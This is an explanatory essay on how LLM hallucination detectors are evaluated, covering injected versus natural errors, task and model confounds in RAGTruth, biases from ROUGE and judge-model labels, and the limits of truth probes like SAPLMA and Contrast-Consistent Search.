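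Lynx 70B's 80.2% accuracy on RAGTruth is also lower than the 82.2% a program would score by labeling every answer faithful, since 740 of the 900 answers are faithful.

Llama 3 had slightly more room to improve on RAGTruth, where it started at 83.8%, than on CovidQA, where it started at 85.0% and gained 12.5 points. Lack of room for improvement therefore doesn't explain the contrast. Training removed 83% of Llama's mistakes on CovidQA and 45% on PubMedQA, but increased its mistakes on RAGTruth by 22%.

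Chance might explain why the RAGTruth score fell, but not why the change is so far below the gains on the four sets made with the prompt. A drop of 3.6 points on 900 answers is a net loss of about 32 correct verdicts. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly −7 to 0 points for the change, and even the upper end is far below those gains.

Label balance is a more serious objection. Half of the answers in Lynx's training data were wrong, according to Ravi and colleagues, compared with 18% in RAGTruth. Training may have made Lynx more likely to flag answers, which lowers accuracy when errors are uncommon. Suppose that Llama caught 80 of the 160 errors and passed 674 of the 740 faithful answers, which gives its published accuracy of 83.8%. If Lynx caught 128 errors and passed 594 faithful answers, its accuracy would be lower, at 80.2%, but balanced accuracy would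 rise from 0.71 to 0.80. By that measure, Lynx would have become a better detector of natural errors. But if Lynx caught only 60 errors and passed 662 faithful answers, its accuracy would still be 80.2% while its balanced accuracy would be 0.63, so the published accuracies can't show whether training made it better or worse at detecting natural errors.

Lynx's FinanceBench result may partly reflect some skill at checking numbers, in addition to any familiarity with GPT-4o's changes. Financial questions often require a calculation, as DROP's questions do, so Lynx could have carried that skill over from DROP.

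Judges without this training provide a useful comparison. GPT-4o averaged 86.7% on the four sets made with the prompt and 84.3% on RAGTruth, and GPT-4 Turbo 85.3% and 85.0%. For these strong judges, the two kinds of test came out about equally hard in terms of accuracy. Llama 3 70B averaged 77.4% on the four sets, six points below its RAGTruth score, whereas Lynx averaged 88.9%, nearly nine points above its own. (Levels of accuracy are hard to compare across these sets, because passing everything scores 50% on the four and 82.2% on RAGTruth. The two Claude 3 models in the same table have identical figures on three sets, probably a copying mistake, so they are no help here.)

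Which detector looks better also depends on the test. Ravi and colleagues write that Lynx 70B had the highest accuracy on every task, but GPT-4o scores higher on FinanceBench and RAGTruth in their table. Lynx leads GPT-4o by 8.3 points on PubMedQA and trails it by 4.1 points on RAGTruth.

After the weak RAGTruth result, they trained another version with 2,000 more RAGTruth examples. It scored 85.8% on RAGTruth, two points above the original Llama, but its scores on the four sets made with the prompt fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Some of the improvement on RAGTruth may come from regularities within that dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing detectors with naive classifiers and testing them on a dataset they weren't trained on.

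### When natural errors are harder to find

A detector can do worse on natural errors because they are harder to detect, even if it learned no shortcut. Judges that never trained on injected errors can show how large this effect is, since they could not have learned the injection procedure from labels.

*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built such a comparison from image captions. Gemini 3 Pro described 1,000 images, and annotators corrected its mistakes, which gave the exact position of each natural error. Gemini 3 Flash then put new errors into the corrected captions. To remove the easy ones, the researchers ran two rounds in which GPT-5.2 searched each altered caption without the image, and they discarded every error it found.

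Despite this filter, the injected errors were far easier to find. When asked to mark the wrong words in a caption, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.64 on injected errors and 0.10 on natural ones. GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07. Trouble spotting its own mistakes might explain Gemini 3 Pro's low score on natural errors, since it wrote the captions, but it wouldn't explain GPT-5.4's.

The gap appears within individual error types, so a different mix of types doesn't explain it either. For mistakes about text in the image, Gemini 3 Pro marked 88% of the wrong words when the errors were injected and 40% when they were natural. For mistakes about where things are, the figures were 63% and 9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to how the errors arise, since an injected error is a local change to a clean text, while a natural error is connected to the rest of what the model wrote.

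The judges' F1 scores on injected errors put them in nearly the same order as their scores on natural errors, with a rank correlation of 0.856. Injected errors may therefore be good enough for choosing between untrained judges, even though they are a poor guide to how many natural errors the chosen judge will find. The Lynx results suggest that this doesn't hold for a detector trained on the same kind of injected error.

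The gap is much smaller in some settings. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of hardware designs written as code. Each of the 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a real bug from a language model, and a version with one injected change, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 injected ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%).

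An audit of the same benchmark found that bad labels can make natural errors look harder to detect than they are. Most models had seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one generator. All of those misses came from three faulty test items, and nine of the twelve models caught every bug in the remaining items.

Developers can also build a procedure into a detector without training it. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a score used to decide whether to withhold a model's answer to a question about a database. The score combines several checks based on a checklist, and the researchers planted 60 errors of each of eight kinds from that checklist. The four rule-based checks withheld every planted error of their kind, and the checks that rely on a language model withheld 70% to 90%. The score withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that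 the model had actually produced.

Even that figure overstates how well the score detects natural errors, because the score also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers before anyone had planted errors in them. It withheld natural errors only slightly more often than correct answers.

### Rare errors in real software

Researchers who train programs to find bugs met the same problem on a larger scale. Real bugs are scarce, so they insert bugs into working code, for example by replacing a variable with another from the same function. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) reports that detectors trained this way scored above 90% on held-out injected bugs, but their precision on real software repositories was below 10%, and in one case 2%.

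Much of that drop could happen without any change in the detector's ability to tell buggy code from correct code. Take a detector with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. On a test set in which half the programs contain a bug, its precision is also 90%. If only 1% contain a bug, precision is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. He and colleagues cite an estimate of one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones, and at that rate precision would be below half a percent. A comparison of accuracy on a balanced test with precision in the field therefore says little about shortcuts.

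He and colleagues fine-tuned a code model called CuBERT on a balanced set of injected variable bugs, and it was almost perfect on a test set made the same way. They then replaced the injected bugs in the test set with real ones from the history of GitHub projects, keeping the same balance. Precision dropped by 7% and recall by 56%. Finally, they added a large amount of correct code to imitate real repositories, which brought precision down to 3%. Switching to real bugs therefore caused the drop in recall, while most of the drop in precision came from making bugs rare.

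Their main test set has 336 functions with a real variable bug and 61,539 without one. A detector trained only on injected bugs caught 35.4% of the real bugs with a precision of 3.4%, which implies that it flagged about 5% of the correct functions. If it had caught 90% of the bugs with the same false alarm rate, its precision would still have been only about 8%.

Another experiment controlled for how rare bugs were in the training data. All detectors trained first on balanced data with injected bugs, then on data in which bugs were as rare as in real projects. The bugs in this second round were injected in one version and real in the other.

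| Type of bug | Bugs in the second round | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | Injected | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| Wrong variable | Real (626) | 64.8% | 13.7% |
| Wrong operator | Injected | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Wrong operator | Real (872) | 52.3% | 44.0% |

With the balance unchanged, adding a few hundred real bugs to the training data roughly doubled precision for both types of bug. Recall doubled for variable bugs and rose more than sevenfold for operator bugs. The injected bugs were still useful, because a variable-bug detector trained only on the realistic set flagged nothing.

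These test scores also held up reasonably well in use. The researchers ran the best variable-bug detector on 1,118 other GitHub repositories and inspected 100 of its 427 warnings. Fifty identified bugs and another ten identified code quality problems, so precision was 50%, or 60% counting the quality problems, compared with 64.8% on the test set.

### Medical images, translation and clinical notes

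The drop can also be modest. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) studied programs that sharpen low-quality brain scans and sometimes add anatomy that isn't there. They injected errors by altering small patches of the sharpened scans. Some errors conflicted with the original low-quality scan, and others were compatible with it but still wrong. They then trained a detector that compares the sharpened scan with the original.

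On held-out injected errors, the detector's AUROC was 0.91 for errors that conflicted with the original scan and 0.77 for errors compatible with it. On 300 images from three real sharpening programs that the researchers labelled by hand, the AUROC was 0.73. If most of the real errors were compatible with the original scan, the drop would be only 0.04, which could be sampling error with 300 images. If they were a mixture of both kinds, the drop would be larger.

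The labels could account for some of it. Two experts who marked hallucinated patches in 50 images agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Even an excellent detector can't score well against labels that experts dispute. The images also changed along with the errors, because a different type of program had produced the training images.

*Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) reports strong results for a translation hallucination detector on injected errors, but no score on natural ones. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke corrupted English translations of Sinhala sentences, for instance by swapping names or replacing words with their opposites. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.970 on translations of Sinhala sentences that were not in the training set. A second version, trained and tested without the Sinhala text, still reached 0.850, so much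 about the labels can be predicted from the English alone.

Removing the Sinhala source at test time lowered the full detector's AUROC to 0.507. The detector flagged every correct translation when it was paired with the wrong Sinhala sentence, compared with 4.5% when it was paired with the right one. The detector clearly uses the source, but without a matching one it flagged every sentence, good or bad, so these results can't show how much it also relies on traces of the corruption when the matching source is present.

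Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then ran the detector on the output of eight translation systems. It flagged between 51 and 433 of 1,485 sentences, depending on the system. Nobody labelled these translations, so we don't know how many flags were right, and the researchers say they haven't verified that the detector transfers to natural errors. They expect false alarms on harmless rewording, because their procedure sometimes labelled synonyms such as "stated" and "said" as errors.

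Human-annotated datasets can still contain injected errors. *MedHal* (2025) trained detectors for clinical text on synthetic data and evaluated them on three human-annotated datasets. In two of them, medical students or clinical experts marked mistakes in summaries written by language models. In the third, medical students put errors into clinical notes by hand. Good performance on the third would show that a detector transfers from one way of making errors to another, but it would be little evidence that the detector catches the mistakes a model makes when summarising patient records.

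The most favourable result for training on injected errors comes from peer review. The *HalluPeer* detector trained only on injected errors and caught all 20 natural errors in real reviews, but it also raised many false alarms.

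## Does testing on natural errors remove the problem?

A test on natural errors removes the traces of injection, because nobody altered the texts. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a detector on each of three question-answering datasets and tested each version on held-out answers from the same dataset. F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, which has injected errors. On the two datasets with natural errors, it was 0.671 (RAGTruth) and 0.663 (TRIVIA+, the researchers' own dataset). Errors are rarer in these two datasets, which lowers F1, but a detector with the sensitivity and specificity measured on HaluEval would still score about 0.99 if one answer in five contained an error.

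Natural data also has a generation procedure. Someone chose the tasks, the models that wrote the answers, the answers to label, and the people or programs that labelled them. Any of these choices can create a shortcut.

### Pooled tasks in RAGTruth

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models answer everyday questions using retrieved web passages, summarise news articles, and write overviews of restaurants and nightlife venues from structured records. In this last task, called data-to-text writing, the prompt contains a list of fields in JSON format and up to three customer reviews. One record gives a restaurant's WiFi as "no", but Llama-2-7B's overview mentions free WiFi.

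Annotators found hallucinations in 68.6% of the data-to-text answers, 29.1% of the answers to questions and about 30% of the summaries. For Llama-2-7B alone, the rates were 86%, 52% and 46%.

Zuzanna Dubanowska and colleagues, in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, measured how well a detector could do using only these differences. Their rule flags every data-to-text answer and no others. Its AUROC on Llama-2-7B's answers is 0.712, compared with a published 0.704 for SAPLMA, a probe trained on the model's hidden states. *ReDeEP* (2024) introduced a detector that compares how much the model attends to the supplied text with how much its stored knowledge changes the answer. The two versions of that detector scored 0.733 and 0.746.

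The test set has 150 of Llama-2-7B's answers for each task. The published error rates, which are lower than those for the whole dataset, imply errors in 123 data-to-text answers, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries. The rule catches 123 of the 226 errors (54.4%) and passes 197 of the 224 correct answers (87.9%). For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so the rule's score is the average of these two percentages, 0.712.

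Scores within each task look very different:

| Detector | All tasks pooled | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all data-to-text | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA, as rerun by Dubanowska and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

ReDeEP scored 0.40 on data-to-text answers, which is worse than guessing, but this estimate is rough because only 27 of those answers were correct. All three real detectors scored higher on the pooled data than on any single task.

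This can happen because AUROC compares every error with every correct answer, including answers from other tasks. The test set gives 226 × 224 = 50,624 such pairs, and 73% of them mix two tasks. In 48% of all pairs, the error comes from data-to-text and the correct answer from another task, so a detector gets the pair right just by giving data-to-text answers higher scores. The same scoring gets the pair wrong when the correct answer comes from data-to-text and the error from another task, but only 5% of pairs are of this kind.

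When results are reported separately for each task, only answers from the same task are compared, so recognising the task doesn't help. Based on the combined published figures, ReDeEP correctly ordered about 55% of the same-task pairs and 80% of the mixed pairs. The rule that flags all data-to-text answers gets 50% and 79%. Differences between tasks could therefore account for nearly all of ReDeEP's advantage over guessing.

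Neither ReDeEP nor SAPLMA takes the task as an input, but a model's activations contain that information. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's last layer to recognise JSON prompts, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the test set. This shows only that a detector could identify the task. The detectors' weak scores within tasks are better evidence that they depend on task information.

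The task may be a legitimate warning sign, since these models did make more mistakes when writing from records, but it doesn't show which of the restaurant overviews are wrong. Whoever runs such a system already knows the task and needs a detector to find those errors.

The detector that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on RAGTruth had an F1 of 78.7% overall, with 88.1% on data-to-text, 68.2% on questions and 59.1% on summaries. The data-to-text figure is less impressive than it looks, because flagging everything would give an F1 of about 78% on that task. GPT-4-turbo, prompted as a judge, came close to doing that, with an F1 of 78.3%, a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 64.3%. Lynx's published RAGTruth result is a single accuracy figure, so it can't be broken down by task.

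### Moving to another dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues also tested detectors on tasks and datasets other than the ones they were trained on. A logistic regression trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56. In this experiment, its AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained on, which is close to the chance level of 0.5, so changing the task could not reduce its performance much.

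They then trained detectors on all of RAGTruth and tested them on Llama-2-7B's answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. The logistic regression scored 0.514, ReDeEP 0.516 and SAPLMA 0.552. The logistic regression scored 0.509 when trained only on RAGTruth's questions, which resemble SQuAD's more than the rest of RAGTruth does. A logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.686, so the activations contained information that predicted SQuAD's labels.

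Changing the dataset also changed what the label meant. RAGTruth's annotators marked any passage in a long answer that the source didn't support. For SQuAD, the researchers had Llama 3 70B compare each answer with a reference answer. A detector could have learned RAGTruth's labelling rule and still failed on SQuAD's, so the near-chance scores don't prove that it had learned only the task.

ReDeEP isn't trained in the usual sense, but its developers tune its settings on labelled data. With settings chosen on RAGTruth, its AUROC for Llama 3 8B on Dolly, another dataset of natural errors, was 0.50, compared with 0.62 when the settings were chosen on Dolly itself.

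### Pooled models

Reporting results separately for each task doesn't remove differences between the models that wrote the answers. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucination rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth's question-answering task.

A detector could score above chance on RAGTruth just by recognising OpenAI's writing. If it passed every answer by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and flagged all the others, it would catch 93% of the errors in the question-answering task and pass 44% of the correct answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.69 (calculated from Niu and colleagues' published counts). It would be useless to a company that runs only one model. Scores therefore need to be separated by model as well as by task. *PARALLAX* (2026), which compared 22 detection methods while controlling for dataset artefacts, found none significantly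 better than chance on RAGTruth.

### Human labels

The labels in a natural dataset depend on rules that somebody had to write. RAGTruth's annotators marked statements as hallucinations if the source didn't mention them, even if they might be true. They also marked cases where a field in a restaurant's record was empty and the model treated that as a "no". The second rule applies only to data-to-text writing, so it adds to the very difference in rates that the shortcut exploits. (Niu and colleagues tagged both kinds of case, so other researchers can relabel them.)

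Annotators also miss errors. Two people labelled each RAGTruth answer and agreed on 91.8% of them, but both could still be wrong. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that a later review of 408 answers raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Their own review of 2,675 answers found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels. A detector that correctly flagged one of the missed errors would have been penalised for a false alarm under the original labels.

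Later additions to RAGTruth have labels from other sources. For *ReDeEP*, three annotators with graduate-level qualifications labelled answers by Llama 3 8B. *LEMON* (2026) added answers from three more models and used another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to mark the errors. An audit of 90 of those answers found that Qwen mostly erred by flagging too much, especially in question answering and data-to-text writing. Two papers that report results on "RAGTruth" may therefore have used labels produced by different procedures.

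### Labels from word overlap

Many studies of question answering label answers with a program instead of human annotators. The program compares each answer with a reference answer and labels it a hallucination if the two share too few words. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the score is their F1. A common cut-off is 0.3.

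This rule penalises long answers. If the reference answer is "Alexander Graham Bell" and a model gives the full name in a sentence of *n* words, recall is 1, precision is 3/*n*, and F1 is 6/(*n* + 3). At 18 words, F1 falls below 0.3, so the program labels the correct answer a hallucination. The wrong answer "Alexander Graham Edison" scores 0.67, so the program does not label it a hallucination.

Any detector that gives higher scores to longer answers will therefore agree with these labels more often than it should. *The Illusion of Progress* measured the effect by scoring the same detectors twice, once against ROUGE labels and once against labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer was correct. The largest changes were for Mistral 7B. These are the AUROCs for its answers to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries:

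| Method | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy ranked last of these four under ROUGE and first under the judge. Eigenscore and eRank, both computed from the model's internal representations, had correlations with answer length of 0.89 and 0.80 for Mistral. The paper gives perplexity's fall as 45.9%, but that is the loss divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the fall is 31%.

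ROUGE labels don't inflate every result. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity's average score over three datasets was slightly higher with judge labels (0.725) than with ROUGE labels (0.715).

Another experiment in *The Illusion of Progress* repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding information. The AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

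With judge labels, answer length still did as well as some of the published methods. With five example answers in the prompt, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.693 for Mistral, about the same as Eigenscore (0.694) and above perplexity (0.635). The average length of several sampled answers reached 0.713, and only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. For Llama, the length of a single answer was the weakest of the methods at 0.671, and perplexity was the best at 0.784.

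Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Across four models and four datasets, length did well under word-overlap labels but ranked last under judge labels. Refusals, which *The Illusion of Progress* counted as hallucinations, may again explain part of the difference.

### Labels from a judge model

A judge model makes mistakes too, and their effect depends on whether they are related to the detector's scores. Santilli and colleagues proved that unrelated mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5 but don't systematically favour any method. Suppose that a share *a* of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, and a share *b* of those labelled wrong are really correct, at random. Then

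measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 10% of each group were mislabelled, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.74, and the detectors' ranking would stay the same. But if the labels and a detector share a bias, that detector can look better or worse than it is. In the ROUGE experiments, the shared bias is length. When a judge provides the labels, the bias could be a preference for some style of writing, or a tendency to miss certain errors if the same model also serves as the detector.

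Chen and colleagues measured the effect of such an overlap. They had a commercial language model label answers in TRIVIA+, then tested a detector that used the same judging prompt with three examples added. The detector's F1 was 0.929 against the model's labels and 0.692 against human labels. Every error in the test was natural, but the labeling model and the detector used the same basic prompt, so the higher score mostly measures agreement between two versions of the same judge.

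The usual safeguard is to compare the judge's labels with human ones. *The Illusion of Progress* had three annotators check 200 of Mistral's answers, and the judge agreed with them far better than ROUGE did (0.723 against 0.142). But the researchers picked the sample to include cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so neither figure measures agreement on ordinary answers. People also make mistakes. On TRIVIA+, a single trained annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence.

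### Choosing which answers to label

To reduce the amount of labelling, researchers often look for answers that are likely to be informative. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose summaries that detectors disagreed about. They ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models and kept articles for which at least seven of the ten summaries were disputed. After removing faulty articles, they had 660 summaries. The best detector tested on these, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, and GPT-4o had 56.3%.

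Part of this difficulty comes from choosing summaries on which detectors disagree. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, either two or three of them are right. On a set made up entirely of such cases, their average accuracy must lie between 40% and 60%, however good they are on ordinary summaries. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of models and detectors apply only to challenging cases.

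Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran the same detectors on FaithBench and three other datasets of natural errors. Using the same prompt on each, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 85.1% on RAGTruth's summaries, 81.6% on summaries of meetings, 80.4% on older news summaries and 62.5% on FaithBench. GPT-4o was used to help select the FaithBench cases, which could have lowered its score there. But o3-mini, which was not used in the selection, also dropped from 83.2% on RAGTruth's summaries to 63.3% on FaithBench.

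GPT-4o's score on FaithBench also rose from 56.3% to 62.5% between the two papers, which used different labelling rules. Bao and colleagues counted questionable cases as hallucinations, while Tamber and colleagues left them out, along with harmless additions that were true but not in the article. Even experts found these cases hard to label. In the first round, annotators sometimes agreed no more often than they would by chance, though agreement improved after they discussed their differences.

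When Tamber and colleagues added nine other summaries of the same article to the prompt, with the annotators' labels, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose substantially, to 84.0%. The model may have learned from these examples which parts of the article models tend to get wrong, or what these annotators counted as hallucinations. It wouldn't have the same help with a new article that had no labelled summaries.

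Selection doesn't always change the difficulty this much. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept questions on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, to find more hallucinations. They worried that this would leave out subtle errors, but detectors' AUROCs differed by at most 0.05 between answers with different amounts of overlap.

### Older and newer summarisers

Natural errors also change as models improve. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine human-labelled datasets of news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The newest group contains BART, PEGASUS and T5, which are now old themselves. These are the balanced accuracies of four detectors on CNN/Daily Mail summaries:

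| Detector | Oldest summarisers | Middle group | Newest summarisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| ChatGPT, asked directly | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

Of the nine detectors tested, QAFactEval ranked first on the oldest summaries and fifth on the newest. QuestEval rose from last to third, although its score hardly changed. Tang and colleagues attribute the high scores on old summaries to obvious mistakes, such as repetition, that newer models rarely make. The old and new summaries therefore differ in what clinical researchers call case mix. About 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries came from the oldest group, so a pooled score mostly measures how well a detector finds those obvious mistakes.

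Newer summaries weren't always harder to check. On XSum, QAFactEval scored 60.5% on the oldest group and 65.9% on the newest.

The ranking also depended on how the researchers set the threshold. The figures in the table use a separate threshold for each source dataset and age group. When Tang and colleagues gave each detector a single threshold for all the newest CNN/Daily Mail summaries, QuestEval came first with 70.2% and SummaC-Conv fell to 61.0%. A company checking a new summariser would be closer to the single-threshold case, since it wouldn't have labelled examples from that summariser for setting a new threshold.

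## Do probes on a model's internal states find falsehood?

A probe's input is a language model's activations instead of the text. If some of those activations indicate whether a statement is true, a probe could learn to use them from any collection of true and false statements, and the method used to make the false ones wouldn't matter much.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gave a reason to expect such a signal. A language model predicts the next word, and the words that follow a false sentence tend to differ from those that follow a true one. A text may call "The sun orbits the Earth" an old misconception, but after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to mention other planets. A model would therefore make better predictions if its internal state reflected that a sentence was false.

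Activations also contain other information, such as the type of task in the prompt. A probe learns whatever best predicts its labels, so it can learn a shortcut from activations just as a text classifier can from words.

### How SAPLMA works

Azaria and Mitchell called their probe SAPLMA, short for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations. They trained it in four steps:

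1. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them false. For five topics, a program filled sentence templates from a table. It used the correct row for a true statement ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and a random other row for a false one ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth topic, ChatGPT wrote scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.
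2. They ran each statement through a language model and saved the activations of one layer at the last word piece, a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. They trained a small neural network to turn those numbers into a probability that the statement is true. The language model itself stayed the same.
4. They trained on five topics, tested on the sixth, and repeated this until each topic had served as the test.

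A network trained on the best layer of OPT-6.7B, an open model, had an average accuracy of 71%, and one trained on the best layer of Llama 2 7B had 83%. The same network trained on the output of BERT, an older and smaller language model, had only 54%.

Holding out a topic is a stricter test than a random split, since a word that identifies false statements about cities is unlikely to help with chemical elements. But the same row-swapping program made the false statements for five of the six topics, so each of those statements combines a name with a value that belongs to something else. A probe that detected such mismatches would do well on a new topic, whether or not it detected falsehood in general.

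Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, made the mismatches less obvious. They kept the templates but chose wrong values to which the tested model assigned about the same probability as the right one. They also dropped facts that the model didn't seem to have learned. On the five topics built from tables, SAPLMA's accuracy with Llama 2 fell from 83% to 74%, or 77% after retraining on the more plausible statements. Implausible values therefore explain some of the original score, but without them the probe still kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

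### Reading a text and writing one

In these tests, the model read statements that a program had written, whereas a hallucination detector in ordinary use has to judge sentences that the model writes itself.

A model's activations at a given word depend only on the words up to that point, so a model that reads its own answer after the same prompt has the same activations as when it wrote the answer, apart from rounding. But the errors tend to differ depending on whether a program or the model chose the words. A program can put "34" in a sentence about hydrogen even if the model would hardly ever write it, whereas the model's own mistakes are usually words to which it assigned a fairly high probability. If such a mistake doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned, the activations may contain nothing that would let a probe find it.

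Some natural errors do conflict with what the model has learned. Azaria and Mitchell give the example "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger." The town is in Morocco, which isn't a republic. Once the model had written "the republic of", it could no longer finish the sentence correctly, even if it had learned where the town is. A probe might catch an error like this.

"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" tested the SAPLMA probe on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written, which three people checked with web searches. Accuracy at the layer that had worked best on statements supplied to the model fell from 71% to 60%, and the best layer on the new sentences reached 64%. Part of the problem was the threshold, because the probe rated about 70% of the sentences as true when only 49% were. A threshold chosen on some of the new sentences raised the best accuracy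 to 71% on the rest. The best AUROC was 0.76, so the probe carried some information about the model's own errors.

Servedio and colleagues trained and tested SAPLMA on sentences that the models had written. They asked a model each trivia question ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly about half the time. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. The best average accuracy was 59% with Llama 2 and 58% with OPT.

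This test is demanding because every question supplies right and wrong answers in roughly equal numbers, so the probe gains nothing by recognising hard questions. But a model that is right half the time may be guessing, in which case no probe could tell its correct guesses from its wrong ones. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied one reason a model's own errors can be hard to detect. The researchers trained small models on profiles of invented people and controlled how often a surname determined a fact such as birthplace. Some detection methods worked well when surnames were uninformative, but their performance fell sharply when the surname determined the fact 90% of the time. The models had learned to guess from the surname, and they guessed confidently about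 people they had never encountered.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They grouped the questions by how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Every detection method, including linear probes, performed worse as this overlap increased. In the group with the most overlap, most methods barely beat chance.

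Some detectors that seem to measure a model's uncertainty about its own writing have learned from another model's text. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, gave Llama 3.1 8B answers from existing datasets, including HaluEval and RAGTruth, and trained a detector on the probabilities it assigned to each word. A low probability means that Llama would have been unlikely to write the word, but the model that did write it may not have been uncertain. The detector's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for answer length, so it had learned more than length. But the score doesn't show how well it would detect errors in Llama's own answers.

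### What else goes together with truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt SAPLMA for LLaMA 30B, a larger model with 60 layers. They then added a "not" to some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the accuracies on scientific facts:

| Layer | Plain facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
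|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that was unaffected by the "not" would classify a negated statement correctly only when it misclassified the plain one, so its accuracy on negated statements would be roughly 17% to 19%. The actual scores are higher, so the negation had some effect, but they are still worse than guessing.

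For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain versions of the test facts to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. Even with examples of both the facts and the grammar, the probes did little better than chance.

They argue that this problem is hard to avoid with labelled data. Researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and the true ones tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and written in the style of an encyclopedia. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would score just as well as one that detected truth. Datasets of injected errors are confounded in the same way.

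Training without labels doesn't solve the problem. A method called Contrast-Consistent Search uses pairs made up of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻. It trains a probe *p* to minimise

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. But both terms are also zero for a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one, even though its output contains no information about truth.

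Levinstein and Herrmann's probes learned little more than whether a sentence was negated. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and accuracy at telling true from false was 55%. Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the activations of each group separately to hide the negation, as the method's inventors recommend, but the probes still detected it.

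### Evidence for a general truth direction

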